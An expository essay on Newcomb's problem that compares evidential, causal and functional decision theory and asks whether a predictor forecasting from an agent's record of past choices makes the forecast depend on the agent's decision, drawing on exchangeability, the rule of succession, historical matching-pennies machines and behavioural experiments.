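# Newcomb's problem with a predictor that forecasts from past choices, and whether its forecast depends subjunctively on the agent's decision

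## Newcomb's problem and three theories of how to choose

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a very good record of such forecasts predicted this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

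| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. People still disagree about it because there is a simple argument for each answer. The argument for taking one box is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. The argument for taking both, called the dominance argument, is that the million is already in place or it isn't, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* strengthens the dominance argument with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so you know her advice before she gives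 it.

Ordinary readers were divided too. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Martin Gardner, 1974) included Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Eighty-nine favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. The other 22 suggested cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Nozick leaned towards taking both.

Neither argument depends much on how the predictor makes its forecast. In some versions it scans the agent's brain, and in others the method is unspecified. But it could also extrapolate from the agent's past choices. Using that method makes little difference in principle for two of the three theories below, but it may determine which choice the third recommends.

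### Two things called a track record

In Nozick's 1969 wording, the agent knows that the being "has often correctly predicted your choices in the past" and, so far as the agent knows, has never got one wrong. The agent also knows that the being has often correctly predicted what other people, many of them similar to the agent, chose in this particular situation. Nozick doesn't specify there what the agent's own earlier choices were about. In his restatement in Gardner's column, the being has predicted the agent's choices "in many other situations" and other people's choices in this one, so in that version the agent has never faced the boxes before. The being, which Nozick pictures as a graduate student from another planet, measures the state of the agent's brain before it predicts.

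Later versions of the problem vary these details. In Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001), the predictor has "an excellent track record of predicting your choices", while the textbook's predictor has a history with many other people. Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" and gave no figure for the being's reliability. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) uses 90 percent for the sake of calculation.

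All of these describe the predictor's *accuracy history*, meaning how often it has been right before. This history is the agent's evidence that the predictor is reliable. The agent's *record* is the list of the agent's own past choices, regardless of what anyone forecast about them. A predictor may or may not use the record as input. Two kinds of predictor could each have a 99% accuracy history: a *record-based predictor*, which computes its forecast from the record alone, and a *modelling predictor*, which simulates the agent's way of deciding or reasons about it.

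The two lists are easy to confuse because one series of games can supply both. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines a player who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, with a Professor Laplace predicting correctly every time. These games produce both a flawless accuracy history and a record of twenty thousand past choices. But the player often chose as randomly as he could, at the last moment, and a record of past choices would be of little help in forecasting choices like that. Leslie's explanation is that the professor owns a computer replica of the player that runs faster than the player does. So an accuracy history can sometimes carry information about the predictor's method, though it usually won't be enough to identify it.

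Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defines a Newcomb problem broadly enough to include a forecast made from a list of past choices. His definition requires only that the million depends on some "potentially predictive process", one whose outcome could warrant a prediction of the choice, and that the agent's present act has no effect on whether the million arrives. Nobody needs to form a belief about the agent. Lewis calls simulation the prime example of such a process. He sets aside the other kinds, "if such there be", and extrapolation from a record is one of them.

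### What each theory computes

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. The agent asks how likely each state of the world is on the supposition that it performs the act. In the notation of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that compares the three theories, the value of an act *a* is

U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · u(*a*, *s*),

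where the sum runs over the states *s* and u(*a*, *s*) is the worth of the outcome when the agent does *a* in state *s*. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever act the agent chooses, and suppose that money measures value. Then

- one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *p*;
- two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*).

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses an accuracy of 99%, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The two expressions are equal when 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, so *p* = 0.5005, and both acts are then worth $500,500. The EDT agent one-boxes at any accuracy above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

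The assumption that the predictor is equally accurate for both acts matters, particularly for record-based predictors. Lewis states the condition more generally. The probability that the forecast is right given one-boxing and the probability that it is right given two-boxing must average more than (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. Equivalently, the million must be more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody will have a superb record among habitual one-boxers. But it is right with probability 1 about those who one-box and with probability 0 about those who two-box, so the average is 0.5, and an EDT agent who understands this takes both boxes. A high overall success rate isn't enough, because the forecast must also vary with the choice.

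*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are expected to be best. It uses the same formula, but with P(*s* | do(*a*)) in place of P(*s* | *a*). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate do(*a*), the agent sets the act to *a*, recomputes whatever the act causally affects, and leaves everything else unchanged. The act doesn't affect the contents of the opaque box, so the probability *q* that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. An agent who expects a good predictor to have foreseen this reasoning might put *q* at 0.01. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent still takes both boxes. Lewis would take both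 boxes however reliable the prediction process is.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the agent's decision procedure, the function that takes the agent's information and goals and returns a choice. An FDT agent chooses the output of that function that would be best, counting everything that depends on the output. The calculation has the same form as CDT's, except that the agent intervenes on a variable representing the output of its decision function, rather than on its physical act, and then recomputes everything that depends on that variable.

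In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both depend on the output of the agent's decision function. Setting the output to one-boxing makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to two-boxing makes it 1% likely to be full. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's, but the FDT agent gets them only because the graph has an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. Without that arrow, the probability that the box is full would not vary with the output, so the calculation would be the same as CDT's and the agent would take both boxes.

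Yudkowsky and Soares also use the arrow to answer the dominance argument, which compares the two acts while holding the contents of the box fixed. They think this means imagining that an unchanged decision function produces a different act, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They conclude that dominance can't be used to choose between the theories, because each theory constructs hypotheticals in its own way and so has its own notion of dominance. A CDT agent can fairly reply that the physical contents of the box really are fixed. The two sides disagree about what to vary when imagining a different act, but both accept that no signal travels backwards in time.

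### The smoking lesion

If EDT and FDT give the same numbers in Newcomb's problem, we need another case to distinguish them, usually the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent can't tell whether it has the lesion. The lesion is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other.

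An EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while a CDT agent smokes because refraining would not remove it. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper showed that renaming the variables turns Newcomb's problem into this one, with "lesion" replacing the disposition to two-box and "cancer" replacing the forecast. They concluded that a rational agent can't consistently both one-box and smoke. Nozick had used a similar case against EDT-style reasoning. In the version that Gardner printed, a man avoids an academic career because a taste for scholarship would suggest that he had inherited a deadly gene, which Nozick called "perfectly wild" reasoning.

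Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should both one-box and smoke. Their first argument concerns precommitment. A CDT agent will accept a binding promise to one-box if it is offered before the predictor makes its forecast, because the promise raises the agent's chance of getting a million. The same agent will refuse a binding promise not to smoke, even if it is offered before the cancer develops, because the promise does nothing for its health. So even under CDT, the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice.

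The second argument is the FDT calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion works by changing what the agent wants, so she is running one of two decision functions and doesn't know which. Neither function affects whether she gets cancer. If she has the lesion with probability *p*, then smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking, and her risk of cancer is the same either way. They attribute the difference from Newcomb's problem to the fact that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behaviour, while a lesion does neither.

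The lesion case is weak as a refutation of EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge when they call the problem "badly confused". It requires an agent who is ignorant of its own desires. And if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that leads the EDT agent not to smoke would not exist. The case is more useful as a contrast, because it gives a clear example of a variable that correlates with the agent's choice but that an FDT agent holds fixed.

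### Subjunctive dependence

The predictor is related to the choice in a way that the lesion is not. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function, meaning that both would behave differently if its output were different. They use calculators to explain the idea.

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. Their agreement doesn't require the history that calculators on Earth presumably share, since two built independently on opposite sides of the universe would also agree. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator causally. It also depends on it subjunctively,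 because she would have written something else had the display been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both be pink by coincidence. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other in any sense.

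FDT can accommodate an imperfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that faults, such as a cosmic ray corrupting one calculator or errors in a predictor's model, weaken the subjunctive dependence without eliminating it. A harder problem is that a function's output is logically necessary, so an FDT agent has to reason about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning exists, and that nobody knows how to work out from observation which things subjunctively depend on which. Their formal treatment takes the graph of these dependencies as an input. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also admits that a full statement of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. These gaps may not matter much for twins and simulations, because almost anyone would identify the same dependence.

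The line is much less clear for a record-based predictor. A tally of past choices resembles the lesion in that it doesn't reason about the agent. But the agent produced every entry in the tally, perhaps by the same procedure it is running now, and did not produce the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model, a simulation or "a set of notes on scratch-paper". A record of old choices might count as such notes, or it might be only a symptom.

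The result of their precommitment test depends on when the promise binds the agent. A promise to one-box will shape the record, and hence the forecast, if it binds before the first recorded choice. If it binds only after the last recorded choice, it can't affect the forecast of a predictor that uses only the record, even if the forecast has yet to be made, and it does no more good than a promise not to smoke. The philosopher William MacAskill has objected to FDT using predictors that rely on statistical signs of this general kind. It also matters whether the old choices and the new one are *exchangeable*, roughly whether their order makes no difference to their joint probability. But before an FDT agent can one-box on the basis of such a forecast, it needs to know, more specifically, whether the tally would have been different if its decision function had returned two-boxing today instead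 of one-boxing.

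## How past choices become a forecast

Whether the forecast would have been different depends on how the predictor arrives at it. A record-based predictor goes through four steps.

1. It logs the agent's past choices, writing 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, so the record is a string such as 1101.
2. It adopts a statistical model, which is an assumption about how past choices bear on the next one.
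3. It uses the model to calculate the probability that the next choice will be 1.
4. It applies a rule for filling the opaque box. The natural rule is to put the million in if that probability is above one half.

Someone could carry out these steps by hand without any idea why the agent chose as it did. All of the predictor's assumptions about the agent are in the second step.

Suppose for now that every logged choice was between one-boxing and two-boxing. If the record covers other kinds of situation, as in Nozick's restatement of the problem, the predictor also needs a method from outside the record for converting, say, a habit of returning lost wallets into a probability of one-boxing.

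### Exchangeable choices

The simplest model treats the choices as exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. With 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, the sequences 110, 101 and 011 are then equally probable. A predictor using this model needs only the number of choices *n* and the number of one-boxings *k* from the record.

Exchangeable choices need not be independent. If the agent's choices were independent and the predictor already knew the probability of one-boxing, nothing in the record could change the forecast. Exchangeability allows the predictor to start out unsure about the agent and become more confident of one-boxing each time it sees the agent one-box.

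The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about what exchangeability commits the predictor to. For an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no choices, there is a probability distribution μ over the numbers *t* between 0 and 1 such that any particular string of *n* choices with *k* one-boxings has the probability

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∫ *t*ᵏ(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(*t*),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The expression *t*ᵏ(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the string if each choice is an independent toss of a coin that lands on "one-box" with probability *t*. So the predictor reasons as if the agent had a fixed propensity *t* to one-box and the predictor didn't know its value. The distribution μ is the predictor's prior, meaning its opinion about *t* before it has seen any choices.

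The formula follows from the predictor's judgment that order is irrelevant, so the predictor doesn't have to begin by believing in propensities. De Finetti took this to mean that talk of chance is really a way of talking about one's own credences, or degrees of belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025), interprets this as the claim that reasoning about chance isn't really reasoning about a physical magnitude. A predictor can therefore use the formula without supposing that anything inside the agent is set to the value *t*.

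The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose an agent will play twice and is certain to one-box exactly once, with equal probability in either game. The two choices are exchangeable, but one-boxing in the first game rules out one-boxing in the second, and no mixture of biased coins can produce that pattern. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, observing the agent one-box never makes it less likely to one-box in the next game. A predictor that uses the theorem therefore treats the record as the start of a sequence that could continue indefinitely in the same way.

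### The rule of succession

To get a number, the predictor needs a prior. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the forecast for the uniform prior, on which every value of *t* is equally likely. The probability that the next choice is one-boxing is the probability of the record followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the record:

∫ *t*ᵏ⁺¹(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*t* ÷ ∫ *t*ᵏ(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*t*.

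For whole numbers *r* and *s*, the integral of *t*ʳ(1 − *t*)ˢ from 0 to 1 equals *r*! *s*! / (*r* + *s* + 1)!. The numerator is therefore (*k* + 1)! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 2)! and the denominator is *k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

P(next choice is one-boxing) = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which adds one one-boxing and one two-boxing to the record and then takes the frequency of one-boxing. With no record, the forecast is 1/2. With nine one-boxings in ten choices, it is 10/12, or about 0.83, and the predictor fills the box.

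The forecast approaches certainty slowly under this rule. Ten one-boxings in ten choices give a forecast of only 0.92, and an agent would have to one-box 98 times without exception before it reached 0.99, the accuracy Yudkowsky and Soares use for the predictor.

### How accurate a tally can be

The predictor's confidence in its forecast for one agent can be much higher than its overall accuracy. Suppose that propensities in the population really are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the predictor sees one past choice from each agent and always predicts a repeat. An agent with propensity *t* makes the same choice twice with probability *t*² + (1 − *t*)². Across the population, *t*² and (1 − *t*)² each average 1/3, so the predictor is right 2/3 of the time.

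A longer record helps little. With ten past choices from each agent, the best forecast is right about 73% of the time, and with a hundred, about 75%. An endless record would reveal *t* exactly. The predictor would then forecast the more likely choice and be right with probability *t* or 1 − *t*, whichever is larger. Averaged over the population, that probability is exactly 3/4. The remaining errors occur because the agents don't always make the same choice.

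A poor rule for filling the box can cancel the benefit of a long record. Suppose the predictor knows *t* and fills the box at random with probability *t*. It is then right with probability *t*² + (1 − *t*)², which again averages 2/3. Even with an endless record, it does no better than it would by copying a single past choice.

The propensities might not be spread evenly. The Beta(*a*, *a*) distributions, with density proportional to *t*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *t*)ᵃ⁻¹, are a convenient family of alternatives. Setting *a* = 1 gives the uniform prior. Larger values of *a* concentrate the propensities around one half, and smaller values concentrate them near 0 and 1. After one observed choice, the probability of a repeat is (*a* + 1) / (2*a* + 1).

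| *a* | What the agents are like | Accuracy from one past choice | Accuracy from an endless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most choose nearly at random | 52.4% | 58.8% |
| 1 | Propensities are spread evenly | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | Many lean strongly one way | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | Most nearly always repeat themselves | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| 0.01 | Almost all nearly always repeat themselves | 99.0% | 99.3% |

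For the predictor to be right 99% of the time from one past choice, *a* must be about 0.01. Only about one agent in twenty then has a propensity between 1% and 99%, and each of the others makes the same choice almost every time. An endless record would therefore make the predictor only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than one past choice does.

If a predictor that only counts past choices has a very accurate record, either the agents almost never vary their choices or the predictor is selective about whom it plays with. It could accept only agents who have made the same choice 98 times in a row, although under the uniform prior only about one agent in fifty would qualify. It would have to accept habitual two-boxers as well as habitual one-boxers, or it would fail Lewis's condition.

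Even an accuracy of two in three for each act is far above the EDT agent's threshold of 0.5005. The threshold applies only if the agent's choice still gives it evidence about the forecast, which depends on whether the agent already knows its own record of past choices.

### When the order of the choices matters

A tally treats 0000011111 and 1010010110 as the same record. Each contains five one-boxings in ten choices, so the rule of succession gives 1/2 for both. But the first agent may have taken both boxes five times, found the opaque one empty each time, and changed its mind. It would then be odd to give its old two-boxings as much weight as its recent one-boxings.

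The predictor could count only recent choices. The last five choices in the first record are all one-boxing, which gives a forecast of 6/7, or about 0.86. A short window adapts quickly but uses less evidence, so the predictor is more likely to mistake a chance run for a habit.

A change of decision procedure causes a similar problem, and the record may not show it. Suppose an agent has two-boxed twenty times, then reads about functional decision theory and adopts it. The rule of succession gives a probability of 1/22, or 0.045, that it will one-box next. The old choices came from a function that the agent no longer runs, so the predictor isn't entitled to assume that old and new choices are exchangeable. It should discard the old ones, but it can't tell that from a record of twenty two-boxing choices.

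Exchangeability can also fail when nothing about the agent has changed, as when choices alternate. Schwarz imagines twenty coin tosses that come out HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. He thinks the next toss is more likely to be H than T, because the pattern might well continue. The disorderly sequence THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT also has ten heads and ten tails, but he thinks it could just as easily continue with either. Exchangeability would require the same credence in both sequences, and the same credence in each sequence followed by H. Schwarz concludes that a rational credence isn't exchangeable.

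A small calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the agent will alternate forever, starting with one-boxing, and 999/1,000 to an exchangeable model with a uniform prior. The exchangeable model gives any particular string with ten one-boxings in twenty choices a probability of 10! × 10! / 21!, or about one in 3.9 million. The alternating hypothesis gives the alternating string a probability of 1. After twenty alternating choices, the odds are therefore nearly 3,900 to 1 in favour of alternation. The predictor is almost certain that the agent will one-box next, while the rule of succession still gives a probability of one half.

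Some defenders of de Finetti replace full exchangeability with weaker symmetries, such as Markov exchangeability, which suits sequences where each outcome depends on the one before. Schwarz replies that a reasonable person would be unsure whether the outcomes are random, follow a fixed pattern or each depend on the one before, and that a mixture of these possibilities has none of the symmetries.

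But he also suggests a repair, which is to treat a finite list of simple patterns as a separate possibility. If none of them is correct, the remaining credence can still be a mixture of biased coins, because any individual infinite pattern has probability zero under such a mixture unless the coin always lands the same way. He would treat dependence on the previous outcome as another separate part of the credence. He offers this repair tentatively, as a guess at what de Finetti's followers might have in mind.

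I think the repair is sensible practice for a predictor, which should look for patterns in the agent's past choices and rely on counting the choices only if it finds none. Whether the particular agent's choices are exchangeable matters more than the disagreement about whether an ideal credence should be. Whether they are exchangeable can also depend on what the agent knows. An agent that has seen its record and knows the forecasting rule can work out a deterministic forecast and do the opposite, so the predictor would be wrong every time. People facing Newcomb's boxes have no particular reason to do this, but in some games the goal is to make the predictor wrong.

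### Machines that predicted people from their past choices

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random with equal odds can't lose in the long run, but people are bad at choosing randomly. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a relay machine to take advantage of this. Hagelbarger described his in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956).

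Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, reconstruct how the two machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine classified the state of play by three facts:

- whether the machine had won the play before last;
- whether it had then repeated its choice or switched;
- whether it had won the last play.

This gives eight situations, and the machine had a counter for each. After every play, the counter for that situation went up by one if repeating would have won and down by one if switching would have won. The counter stayed between −3 and +3, so old plays soon stopped affecting it. If the machine had won its last two plays in the current situation, it followed the counter. If it had won only one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

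Shannon's machine was simpler and used about half as many relays. His 1953 memo, quoted at length in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), defines the same eight situations from the human player's side. The machine stored what the player did the last two times each situation occurred. If the player had repeated the previous choice both times, or switched both times, the machine predicted that the player would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random.

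These machines are close to record-based predictors, though they also logged wins and losses, which depended partly on the machines' own play. They predicted from habits, such as switching after two losses, rather than from a simple tally of heads. A tally won't help much against someone trying to be unpredictable, who will presumably choose heads about half the time. The machines can be described as pooling a player's choices within each of the eight situations but not across them.

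*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. If every play had been a fair coin toss, the machine would have won about 4,898, with a standard deviation of about 49. It beat that expected total by more than six standard deviations, so luck is a very poor explanation, but its edge on any one play was small.

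An accuracy of 53.3% is far below that of the near-perfect predictor in the thought experiment, but it is still above the EDT agent's threshold if the accuracy is the same for both choices. The people being predicted were also trying to avoid prediction. They might have been far more predictable in Newcomb's problem, where most would not want to hide their choice.

Bell Laboratories also connected the two machines through an umpire machine and had them play several thousand games. Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software with ten games of 200 plays, and Shannon's design won all ten, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average. Hagelbarger's design led three of them after 50 plays. Breazu and colleagues think the early results were close to random because neither program had collected enough data.

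Breazu and colleagues then wrote a predictor without the old hardware limits. It looks for earlier occurrences of the most recent run of plays, trying longer and longer runs, and predicts from the longest one whose earlier occurrences favour either repeating or switching. Over 200 plays, it beat Hagelbarger's design by 112.6 to 87.4 on average and Shannon's by 113.7 to 86.3. The longest run it ever used was five plays. These contests were between programs, so we can't infer from them how well it would predict people. Breazu and colleagues also tried it on a few people and say it usually won, but they didn't consider those results statistically meaningful.

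The random element in Shannon's machine limited how often an opponent who knew its rule could win. Whenever the last two responses in a situation are the same, the machine's prediction is fixed, so a player who keeps track of all eight situations can win by doing the opposite. The last two responses then differ, so the next time that situation arises the machine chooses at random and the player wins half the time. On that play, the player can make the last two responses the same again, which fixes the machine's next prediction for that situation. The player therefore wins every other play for certain and half of the rest, leaving the machine right only 25% of the time, though few people could keep this up in their heads.

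A player who chooses at random defeats prediction even without knowing the rule. Satat's *Mind Reader*, a student project inspired by the two machines, combined 26 predictors. Some counted recent choices over windows of 5 to 20 plays, some searched for repeating patterns, and others tracked reactions to winning and losing. The program gave more weight to the predictors that had done best so far. In a race to 500 points against a computer that chose at random, it was wrong 50% of the time, and the game lasted 997 of a possible 999 turns.

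More recently, Tian and colleagues went beyond looking for repeated behaviour by assuming that the player reasons about the opponent to some depth. A level-0 player expects the program to repeat its last move. A level-1 player expects the program to reason at level 0 and chooses the best response, and so on. The resulting choices repeat after four levels. The program keeps a probability distribution over the player's current level and over how likely the player is to change level after a win or a loss, and it updates both after every round. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers. A modest edge on each play would be enough to beat most people in a long game, so this result doesn't mean that the program predicted 90% of their choices.

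This program is hard to classify as either a record-based or a modelling predictor. Its only data are the choices and results of earlier rounds, but it makes its forecast by modelling how the player reasons. Knowing a predictor's inputs therefore isn't enough to know what it computes, and the computation may be what matters for FDT.

### How people choose when the forecast comes from data

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky also gave people a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relied on information about the past. They made the predictor a fictitious computer program so that nobody would suspect that the choice could affect the earlier prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes the program as working from a "previously established database". The database could have held the subject's own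 choices, other people's choices or both, so the program only approximates a record-based predictor. Of 40 subjects, 26 took one box and 14 took both.

Shafir and Tversky thought one-boxing had no justification once backwards causation was ruled out. They attributed it to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their choice could influence the outcome without believing that it can. That diagnosis assumes CDT is correct. An EDT agent would also take one box, without any magical beliefs, if it considered the program accurate enough.

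*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments that replace the boxes with a $1,000 offer and a possible $1,000,000 bank transfer. The first didn't explain how the predictor worked. Of the 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks, 84.8% refused the $1,000, the equivalent of one-boxing. In the second, the experimenters added that the machine collects information about people before they arrive and uses it to predict what they will do. The machine had made two million predictions without an error. Only 33.7% of 92 participants refused the $1,000.

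The second experiment added a sentence telling participants that the forecast came from past information, but it also used a different recruitment platform and asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so we can't conclude that the added sentence made people stop one-boxing. The extra questions were meant to make participants think about what happens when the prediction is wrong. The paper attributes the result more to these questions than to the added sentence, partly because Shafir and Tversky had used a similar sentence and still found a majority for one-boxing. Both experiments also excluded more than two thirds of their participants. An experiment that changed only the predictor's method, and based the forecast solely on the subject's own earlier choices, would be a much better test of whether the method matters to people.

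## What a choice reveals when the record is hidden or known

When an EDT agent faces a record-based predictor, its present choice gives it evidence about any past choices it has forgotten. If the agent can see the whole record, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the record contains.

### When the agent doesn't know its record

Suppose the predictor saw one past choice and filled the box if that choice was one-boxing. The agent can't remember what it did. It treats the old choice and the new one as exchangeable and starts with a uniform prior over its propensity *t* to one-box.

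Choosing one box makes high values of *t* more probable, and if *t* is high, the agent probably one-boxed last time too. Because the choices are exchangeable, the agent can apply the rule of succession backwards and infer the earlier choice from the later one. The box is full with probability 2/3 if the agent one-boxes and 1/3 if it two-boxes, so

- one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × 2/3, or about $666,667;
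- two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/3, or about $334,333.

Now suppose the predictor saw three past choices and went with the majority. If the agent one-boxes, its probability density for *t* changes from 1 to 2*t*, and the probability that the record contains *k* one-boxings is

3! / (*k*! (3 − *k*)!) × ∫ *t*ᵏ(1 − *t*)³⁻ᵏ · 2*t* d*t* = (*k* + 1)/10.

Two or three one-boxings therefore have a combined probability of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. By symmetry, the probability of a full box after two-boxing is 0.3. One-boxing is worth $700,000 and two-boxing $301,000. As the record gets longer, these values approach limits of $750,000 and $251,000, because even an endless record makes the predictor right only three quarters of the time under this prior.

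The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, uses nearly the same model in *Decision*. The agent and the predictor each draw a ticket from one urn, which holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. He uses the urn to show that EDT needs very little correlation to recommend one-boxing. The model also makes it possible to work out how little. Let *m* be the mean of the agent's prior for *t*. Two exchangeable choices are both one-boxing with probability *m*² + Var(*t*), where Var(*t*) is the variance of the prior, and so with one recorded choice

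P(full | one-boxing) − P(full | two-boxing) = Var(*t*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

Under a uniform prior, this difference is 1/3, and the EDT agent one-boxes whenever it exceeds 0.001. If *m* is one half, the agent two-boxes only when it knows its own propensity *t* to within a couple of percentage points (a standard deviation below about 0.016).

The agent could get that knowledge by remembering other choices that the predictor never saw. If it starts from the uniform prior and remembers *n* of these choices, the difference is 1/(*n* + 3), regardless of what they were. The EDT agent would be indifferent after remembering 997 choices and would two-box after 998.

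### Accuracy that carries no evidence

These calculations use the probability of the forecast given each choice. A predictor's overall accuracy doesn't determine those probabilities, as Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, pointed out. Suppose 99% of people two-box. A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is then right 99% of the time but, like one that forecasts one-boxing for everybody, it gives an EDT agent no reason to one-box. Other predictors could have the same overall accuracy in the same population:

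| Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 99.5% | $500,000 | $6,051 |
| 99% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A record-based predictor can end up in the first row even if it reads every record carefully. Suppose everyone one-boxes at random 1% of the time. Every long record then shows about 1% one-boxing, so the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone and is right 99% of the time. An agent who knows it is like everyone else learns nothing about its record by one-boxing, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that 1% of people always one-box and the rest never do. The predictor is then right every time, and an agent who doesn't know which group it belongs to can be certain of getting the million if it one-boxes. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, even though the predictor's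 accuracy has risen by only one percentage point.

How often the predictor is right about one-boxers is also easy to confuse with how often people forecast to one-box do so. The predictor in the last row of the table is right about 99% of one-boxers, but half of the people it expects to one-box take both boxes, because two-boxers are so common. Jeffrey shows that fixing both the probabilities of the forecast given each choice and those of the choice given each forecast also fixes the agent's probability of choosing each act. If forecast and choice match with 99% probability in every case, the agent must consider one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely. He considers this a defect in Newcomb's problem, since deliberation is supposed to change how likely the agent is to choose each act. But EDT needs only the probabilities of the forecast given each choice, so a statement of the problem can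 leave the others out.

### When the agent knows its record

Now let the agent read its record before choosing. Two assumptions are needed:

- The agent knows every past choice that the predictor used, including their order if the predictor took order into account.
- Apart from the record, nothing that went into the forecast gives the agent any information about its present choice.

Under these assumptions,

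P(full | act, record) = P(full | record).

The record *screens off* the choice from the forecast, meaning that someone who already knows the record learns nothing more about the forecast from the choice. One-boxing is still evidence that *t* is high, but *t* could influence the forecast only through the past choices, which the agent has already seen.

Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, as in the CDT calculation, and the EDT agent two-boxes whatever its record contains. With the majority-rule predictor, it expects $1,001,000 if it one-boxed all three times in the past and $1,000 if it two-boxed all three times.

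The forecast may still very likely be right. After 98 one-boxings in a row, the rule of succession gives a probability of 0.99 that the agent will one-box again, as forecast. But the box is full whether or not it does. For this agent, the predictor is like the one that always forecasts two-boxing. It is accurate because the choice is easy to guess, and its forecast doesn't vary with the choice.

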